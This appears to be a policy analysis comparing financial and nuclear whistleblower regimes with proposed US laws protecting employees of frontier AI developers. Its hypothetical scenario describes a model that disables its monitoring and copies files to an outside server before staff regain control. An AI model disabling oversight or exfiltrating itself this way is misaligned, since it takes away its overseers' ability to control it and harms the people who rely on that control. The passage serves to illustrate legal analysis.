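For larger awards, the percentage depends on how useful the information was and how much the whistleblower helped investigators. Using the company's internal reporting system is optional but can increase the percentage, while delay can reduce it. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency cut eight awards that year for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it.

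The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. The remaining 15,000 or so are still far more than the NRC receives, but the SEC oversees a much larger industry and accepts tips from anyone, not only employees. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275. Most of those awards were for tips from earlier years, because an investigation has to finish first, so dividing awards by tips does not give a success rate.

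Payments vary greatly from year to year. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The average award fell from about $5.4 million that year to about $1.3 million the next. The 2025 total was the lowest since 2017, and the agency denied all 24 claims it decided in the following quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. The same outlet, which campaigns for whistleblowers, later reported that total payments rose slightly in fiscal year 2026 but the average award was at a historic low (Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). One very large case can account for much of a year's total, so the fall does not by itself prove that the SEC has become less generous. Potential whistleblowers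 still cannot predict what they would be paid when they decide whether to risk their careers.

The SEC also acts against companies that try to keep people from contacting it. Rule 21F-17, which Sayidali and colleagues want to copy for AI companies, prohibits "any action to impede" such contact. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one the statement had stopped from reporting, but KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording. The $18 million penalty in 2024 was against J.P. Morgan Securities, which had asked clients rather than employees to sign restrictive agreements. In both cases the SEC could act without waiting for a whistleblower to lose her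 job and sue.

### Digital Realty and the employee who tells her boss first

Dodd-Frank also gave whistleblowers a stronger claim for retaliation than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had. They can go straight to federal court, usually within six years, and can win double back pay. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, workers must first complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and their back pay is not doubled.

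Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centres. He told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company dismissed him. He had not reported anything to the SEC. Because he had missed the Sarbanes-Oxley deadline, he sued under Dodd-Frank.

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation protections did not cover Somers. The law defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission", and Somers had not done so. The SEC had adopted a rule that also protected people who reported only to their employer, but the Court refused to follow it because the statute was clear. An agency therefore cannot protect internal reports by regulation if Congress has written a definition that excludes them.

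The government, which supported Somers, objected that this would leave out people such as auditors and lawyers, who often must report a problem internally before they may report it elsewhere. The Court answered that they would gain Dodd-Frank's protection as soon as they also reported to the SEC, and that Sarbanes-Oxley covered them in the meantime. It accepted the odd result that an employee who has told both the SEC and her manager can use Dodd-Frank even if the company dismissed her only for the internal report and did not know she had contacted the SEC.

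The safest course for an employee is now to tell the SEC before she tells her boss, or at the same time. Companies then lose the chance to correct a mistake before the government hears of it. Most people's instinct is to mention a problem to a manager first, which leaves them less protected. Grassley's AI bill and the June House draft address this by expressly protecting internal reports.

### What studies have found

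Three studies of financial fraud give some idea of what whistleblowers contribute. They cannot show what would have happened without legal protection, because researchers rarely see frauds that nobody reported.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, more than either auditors or the SEC. The share was 41 percent in health care and 14 percent in other industries. The government is a major customer in health care, and whistleblowers can often claim a reward for exposing fraud against it. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee's name was known, the whistleblower was dismissed, quit under pressure or ended up with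 significantly different duties.

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) combined government records of employees' allegations with the full set of federal enforcement actions for misstated accounts to test whether whistleblowers help once an investigation is under way. Cases with a whistleblower had larger penalties for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for executives, and regulators opened proceedings sooner. These are correlations, and employees may be more likely to report frauds that are unusually serious or easy to prove, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. The sample also excludes allegations that never led to an enforcement action.

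*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money. It studies the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of what the government recovers. Federal appeals courts disagreed about some of the Act's terms, so rewards were easier to collect in some parts of the country than in others. Where the incentives were stronger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, the Department of Justice investigated them for longer, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the extra money had mainly attracted worthless claims, the share of settlements would probably have fallen. The finding applies to fraud with a measurable loss, in which a court can calculate the reward.

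Outcomes at the Department of Labor are much less encouraging. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower provision. Only 3.6 percent of whistleblowers won relief at the initial stage, and 6.5 percent won on appeal within the department. Some others will have received settlements, and weak claims should fail, but Moberly also found that officials interpreted the law's requirements strictly and sometimes misapplied them, to the disadvantage of employees. The figures are old, and in 2011 the department's review board adopted a more generous reading of the Act in *Sylvester v. Parexel*. Still, commentators had praised the provision as among the strongest in the world, which suggests that a whistleblower law should not be judged by its text alone.

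### What may not carry over to AI

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas in 2021 the NRC regulated 93 commercial reactors at 55 sites and about 2,200 users of nuclear materials, according to OSHA. An engineer dismissed by one frontier developer may have to apply to its closest competitors, who may not want a known whistleblower either. Confidentiality is also harder to protect in frontier AI. The NRC does not publish allegation figures for most of its smaller licensees, because a company with few workers could more easily work out who had complained. Even a frontier developer with thousands of employees could identify a whistleblower this way, because perhaps ten of them will have seen a particular test result.

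The small number of companies would also make the NRC's statistical method useless, since a median of five or six laboratories is a poor guide to what is normal. But interviews would be easier. If inspectors could speak to 75 people in one department at Saint Lucie, an AI regulator could regularly interview much of the safety staff at every frontier developer.

A nuclear worker can also compare what she sees with a detailed set of duties. In one of the violations at Millstone, the company modified a cooling system for spent fuel, left out half-inch holes that the design required in the pipes, and ran the system without them until 1995. Anyone with the design drawing could see that the holes were missing. An AI engineer usually has no comparably detailed standard to check her employer's work against. A law as broad as section 211 could still protect her, but an agency would find her report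 harder to confirm and her employer's conduct harder to punish.

Rewards are the least transferable part of the securities model. An SEC whistleblower is paid only if the government collects money. In one case from fiscal year 2025, a whistleblower saved investigators considerable time by explaining complicated transactions and identifying key witnesses. According to the SEC, the whistleblower received nothing because it had collected nothing when it made its final order. In AI, the most valuable reports could usually go unrewarded. An engineer's warning that a model can evade its controls may lead the company to fix it before anyone is hurt. If no law was broken, there will be no penalty and so no award. A programme modelled on the SEC's would therefore pay more for a report of a costly violation than for a report that prevented one.

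The awards might also be too small to persuade people to speak up. The average SEC award in 2025 equaled a little over two years of the median engineer's pay at Anthropic, using Ganz and Koch's figure. Someone with valuable shares in an AI company could lose more than that by speaking up.

Nuclear experience suggests that a safety regulator can attract reports without paying for them. The NRC offers no awards and still receives more than 200 allegations in most years. Some come from the public or from the companies themselves, but many come from current and former workers, who can expect an inspector to understand what they report.

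## A separate law or part of a regulator's powers

Nuclear workers can contest a dismissal through the Department of Labor and report a safety problem to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Of the main frontier AI proposals in Congress, only the June 2026 House draft offered employees something similar, and its successor dropped the employee protections. Among the others, Senator Grassley's bill protects whistleblowers but does not regulate developers, and the rest are regulatory proposals with no whistleblower protections.

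| Proposal | Oversight body | Main new duties | Channel open to employees | Anti-retaliation provision | Danger standard | Sunset clause | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | New independent body | Licences, testing, incident reports | None | None | None | None | None |
| Romney group's framework (April 2024) | Undecided | Licences, evaluations, security | None | None | None | None | None |
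| S. 5616 (December 2024) | New Commerce office | Evaluation before release | None | None | None | None | None |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Department of Energy | Taking part in federal testing | None | None | None | Programme ends after 7 years | None |
| S. 1792, Grassley's bill (2025) | None | None | No new channel | Yes | Yes, for failure to respond to a danger | None | None |
| June draft (2026) | CAISI | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Yes, for incidents only | Yes | Unclear | Duties end after 3 years, but whistleblower section stays | Broad, for 3 years |
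| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Yes, for incidents only | None | None | None | Narrower, but permanent |

None of the seven proposals would require an agency to investigate an employee's report. The two House texts let the oversight body decide whether to read the report, and S. 1792 lets whichever agency receives it decide how to respond.

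### One engineer under five sets of rules

Suppose a frontier developer promises in its published safety framework that if a model's hacking ability crosses a set threshold, the company will stop using it internally until new safeguards are in place. A new model crosses the threshold, but the research team keeps using it because it is so useful. One night the model switches off its monitoring and copies files to an outside server. Staff regain control by morning, and the company does not report the incident to the government.

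An engineer learns of the incident and tells her manager a week after it happens. Two weeks later she writes to the federal office responsible for frontier AI. A month after that, she answers questions from the company's outside auditor, and the company dismisses her. The company is large enough that every duty in the bills applies to it, and those duties have taken effect. The comparison leaves out state law, which might help her in California or New York but not elsewhere.

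The table shows whether each law would protect her three reports and what she could claim afterwards.

| Law in force | Report to her manager | Report to the federal office | Answers to the auditor | Remedy for dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 alone | No | No | No | None |
| S. 1792 alone | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond to a danger | Yes, on the same condition, if the office counts as a regulator | Doubtful | Reinstatement, double back pay |
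| June draft, while its duties last | Yes, as a report of lawbreaking | Yes | Doubtful | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| FRONTIER Act alone | No | No, although she can use the channel | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act with S. 1792 | Yes, as a report of lawbreaking or of a failure to respond | Yes | Doubtful | Reinstatement, double back pay |

Under S. 1792 alone, she could not point to a broken law when she spoke to her manager, because no federal statute requires a company to obey its own risk threshold. She would have to rely on the danger standard. The threshold would be her best evidence, since the company had decided in advance how much hacking ability was too much. The company would answer that it did respond, by restoring the monitoring that same night. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could use any response, however cosmetic, as a defence, and that courts might need years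 to settle what an "appropriate" response is.

The June draft would give her a simpler argument, because it would make companies follow their own frameworks, including for internal use. Her case would still depend on what the company had promised. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, requires a framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, but it does not make the company stop at any particular threshold. If the company had promised only to "consider further safeguards", continuing to use the model might not break any law.

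Timing also matters. A week after the incident, the company would have missed the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline but not the June draft's 15-day one. If the same events happened four years after the June draft became law, neither duty would exist, and she would have to rely on the draft's uncertain cross-reference to the federal employees' danger standard.

Under S. 1792 alone, her letter to the federal office raises a different problem, because the office may not count as a regulator. The obvious recipient would be CAISI, which *A View from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes as the government's "voluntary testing ground" for AI. S. 1792 protects reports to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, but Bullock calls NIST, which houses CAISI, nonregulatory. The whistleblower could argue that the Commerce Department as a whole, which includes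 NIST, is a regulator because it controls exports. Writing to the Attorney General or a member of Congress would be safer.

Both House texts would remove that doubt, because they give the oversight body power to license auditors and write rules. The whistleblower could report the model's escape through the confidential channel, but she would have to report its continued use in a separate letter, because continued use is not a critical safety incident. S. 2938 would give her no channel, but the Secretary of Energy could demand the company's records if the testing programme needed them.

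Her report to the auditor is the least protected under every option, because neither S. 1792 nor the June draft lists auditors among the permitted recipients. This would not necessarily defeat her claim, since by then she had also told her manager and a federal office. If either of those earlier reports contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for talking to the auditor alone. Under S. 1792 alone, it might prove this by showing that she had broken a confidentiality agreement. This would be much harder under either House text, which would require the company to give the auditor access to staff. An engineer who spoke only to the auditor would have no earlier report to rely on.

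The proposals also differ in what would happen to the model. S. 1792 would not require anyone to stop using it, and S. 2938 would not restrict internal use. Under either House text, the Attorney General could ask a court to make the company keep its promise to pause. This route is more realistic than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, because one night's escape may not prove an imminent catastrophic risk.

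By the time of the dismissal, the company would be about 48 days late with its incident report under the FRONTIER Act and could owe up to $48 million for that breach, none of which would go to the engineer.

### The case for a separate law

Congress could protect AI employees before it agrees on how to regulate AI. Senators from both parties sponsor S. 1792, and 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the chairman of the Senate health and labour committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Sayidali and colleagues note that Congress wrote the main financial whistleblower laws only after Enron's collapse and the 2008 crisis. They argue that lawmakers already have enough evidence from AI companies to act and should not wait for a catastrophe.

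A separate law needs agreement on fewer questions, but that has not yet made it quicker to pass. S. 1792 had not left committee a year after its introduction, and the attempt to add it to the defence bill appears to have stalled.

A separate law can also protect people who report dangers that are not yet illegal, which is Bullock's main reason for preferring Grassley's bill to section 113. But Congress could include the same protection in an oversight bill, and nuclear workers already have similar protection in an industry with a strong regulator.

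Grassley's bill, S. 1792, needs no new agency because the Department of Labor already handles retaliation complaints. This was a clear political advantage in early 2026 because the White House, in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", as IAPP reported. S. 1792 fits that instruction better than the FRONTIER Act, which would create an Under Secretary to write rules. But IAPP also noted that President Trump had since changed course on overseeing the most capable models, so the advantage may have shrunk.

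The best reply is that an agency must have the power to act on disclosures, which Ganz and Koch, who strongly favour whistleblower protection, consider "equally important". The Department of Labor could give the engineer her job back, but it has no authority over the model and little expertise to judge whether the model is dangerous.

Gitau and colleagues come closest to presenting whistleblowing as a substitute for regulation. They want the law to protect disclosures to the public when official channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent. They argue that companies could then innovate without burdensome rules on risk management, because insiders would be free to raise the alarm. Ganz and Koch co-wrote that proposal with two others, but the guide they published the same month advises against seeking protection for public disclosures.

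Public pressure can work, as it did when OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit agreements in 2024. But it does not give anyone the power to inspect a company's records or suspend a model. Some of the most worrying information, such as how to get a model to help with a weapon, would also be dangerous to publish.

A separate bill would also keep whistleblower protection out of negotiations over preempting state law. Bullock describes the June draft as a compromise in which Obernolte accepted substantial federal regulation and Trahan accepted broad preemption. Section 113 depended on the draft passing, and when the draft appeared, many observers expected it to fail in committee or in the House because of opposition from industry and members of Congress, according to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

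If the bill stays separate, negotiators cannot give it up in exchange for other provisions, but they also do not need to pass it to complete a deal. Grassley and Coons tried to solve the second problem by attaching their proposal to the defence bill, which would have made it part of a much larger deal. Negotiators could drop it from that bill as easily as the House sponsors dropped section 113.

### The case for putting protection in an oversight law

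New duties for companies give employees' reports more legal force. Under the FRONTIER Act, the engineer could show that her company had missed a deadline, rather than having to persuade a judge that it had handled a danger badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce standards for companies. Each standard would give employees something more definite to report.

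Some of the duties may be hard to apply, however. In her commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Khan warns that its evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and outside audits all depend on methods that do not yet exist. An employee can hardly report that her company ran an evaluation badly if nobody has established how to run it. Simpler duties, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours or keeping a published promise, avoid this problem and would help the engineer most.

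Another argument for including whistleblower protection in a regulator's powers is that a specialist office could understand what employees report and act on it. Bullock wants the government to start building expertise now because he thinks AI could have extremely serious implications for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. He argues that only the federal government could then carry out the complex regulation required, and that it could not acquire the skills in a few months. He doubts that the Commerce Department's current leadership would make this a priority, but he still thinks it is worth having the legal structure ready if political pressure grows.

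The FRONTIER Act shows how weak such an office could be. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's post. Unlike CAISI under the June draft, the new office would have no authorised funding and no power to pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and open the reporting channels. An office struggling to meet that deadline would probably spend little time on employees' reports, which it could lawfully ignore.

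The bill would also make it harder for other agencies to compensate for a weak office. Only the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill expressly bars everyone else in the federal government, including the President, from doing so by other means. If the engineer took her warning to the Department of Energy or a defence agency, officials there could investigate but would have to ask Commerce to suspend the model.

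A regulator can also punish the company. The NRC could keep Millstone's reactors shut until the owner changed how it treated workers, which no individual lawsuit could have done. Neither House text would give an AI regulator a similar power. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register before they operate a frontier model, but to register they would mostly have to name their owners and contacts. The Under Secretary could not refuse or withdraw registration because a company had retaliated against a whistleblower.

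A separate law could include its own penalties. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting the Secretary of Labor fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million. That is about 45 times the double back pay the engineer would receive for a year at median Anthropic pay, including equity. Congress could therefore make retaliation expensive without an AI regulator, but only a regulator could make a company's permission to operate depend on how it treats its staff.

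Rules are also easier to update than statutes. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year. If models developed a new kind of dangerous behaviour, a new rule could require companies to control it, and employees could then report breaches of that rule.

But an agency can loosen its rules as well as tighten them, and it cannot rewrite the whistleblower definition that Congress has enacted, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Digital Realty*. A danger standard applies to any substantial and specific danger a new model creates, without further rulemaking. It is less predictable than a rule, so employees would benefit from having both.

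### What the loss of section 113 shows

The FRONTIER Act's omission of the June draft's whistleblower section is the best available evidence that combining protection with regulation puts the protection at risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan had listed protection from retaliation, transparency and auditing among the draft's main safety requirements, and the draft put all three under one heading, in sections 111 to 113. The Act kept revised versions of the transparency and auditing sections and of the preemption clause, but left out section 113, the whistleblower section.

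The result was a worse bargain for employees, who lost the federal remedy while the limits on state law became narrower but permanent.

However, the sponsors cut far more than whistleblower protection. Bullock counted 45 sections in the draft, including ones on AI lessons in schools and labour market data, while the FRONTIER Act has nine. The sponsors also removed CAISI, its funding and its hiring powers, but kept the oversight system that CAISI would have run. Since they also left the new regulator without a budget, the removal of section 113 does not show any particular hostility to whistleblowers.

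The sponsors had also said the text might change, and they asked for comments before formally introducing a bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Bullock reported that Trahan's office seemed willing to strengthen the whistleblower section, which suggests it had not already decided to give the section up.

By covering whistleblower protection in a separate bill, Grassley may even have made section 113 easier to drop. Gitau and colleagues note that the House has its own version of his bill, H.R. 3460, so the sponsors could have considered section 113 unnecessary. That explanation is speculative.

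The episode therefore shows that including a section in a draft guarantees very little. Showing that section 113 was dropped because the bill combined the subjects would require evidence that the sponsors gave it up to win votes or to satisfy a company or committee, and no such evidence has become public. If the sponsors restore the section in committee, the omission will look like a drafting choice, but if they refuse an amendment to restore it, the case that combined bills are fragile will be much stronger.

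Whistleblower protection already has sponsors from both parties in its own bill, so it does not need a wider deal on AI policy to win bipartisan support. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote in June that AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it. That may be true of regulation, which a future Congress could repeal.

### A permanent remedy and a duty to investigate

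Several of the strongest supporters of whistleblower protection also want regulation. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed Grassley's bill in a statement published by the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), and his group wants federal agencies to set AI standards. Bullock calls the bill the "gold standard" for AI whistleblower legislation and wants a federal oversight law. Congress could combine their ideas by putting the employee's remedy in a permanent statute and passing a separate law for the oversight body that requires it to handle employees' reports.

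The remedy could follow S. 1792, with changes that would help the engineer. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting reports of a danger even if the company had arguably responded to it, so she would not have to argue about what happened that night. They would also protect evaluators and others with access to a model under a written agreement. Congress would still need to protect employees who speak to auditors and evaluators.

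The oversight law would then require the agency to read every report from someone who identifies as a current or former worker at a frontier developer. The agency would have to acknowledge the report, decide whether to investigate, record its reasons and reply to the worker. The European deadlines that Ganz and Koch recommend would suit this duty. The agency would also have to keep the worker's identity from the employer as far as a fair hearing allows.

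The Department of Labor and the oversight body would need to share information, as the department already does with the nuclear regulator. The department would send the oversight body any retaliation complaint that described a danger, and each would investigate without waiting for the other. In the engineer's case, the oversight body could look into the model's escape while the department was still collecting evidence about her dismissal.

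A duty to investigate would burden an office that, under the FRONTIER Act as written, has no funding of its own. The office would have to assess complaints involving some of the world's most sophisticated companies, and many would prove minor, as most did at Millstone. But the duty would cover only reports from developers' current and former workers, and the agency could close a weak report quickly if it gave a reason.

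The duty would also be hard to enforce. American courts rarely order an agency to investigate someone, so officials could meet the deadlines with form letters and do little else. Ganz and Koch want agencies to publish anonymised figures on how many disclosures they receive, how long the cases take and how they end. Congress could use these figures to check whether the agency was doing its job. Because there are so few developers, the agency would have to combine the figures in a way that didn't reveal who had complained.

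Some improvements to the remedy would make the bill harder to pass. Many AI workers hold visas that depend on their employer, so those who lose their jobs may have to leave the country before their cases end. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such workers stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while a complaint is pending. This protection would be valuable, but it would add immigration policy to a bill whose main political advantage is its narrow subject. Congress could pass the basic remedy first and deal with visas separately.

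The order in which Congress passed the two laws would also affect employees' protection. If it passed S. 1792 first, employees would immediately be protected for reporting serious dangers that their companies were ignoring, and that protection would widen automatically when the FRONTIER Act took effect. If it passed the FRONTIER Act first, employees would know about breaches of federal law but have no new federal protection for reporting them.

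Passing whistleblower protections first could weaken the case for regulation if members of Congress treated the problem as solved. It could also strengthen that case, because protected employees could tell Congress about dangers that no agency has the power to stop.
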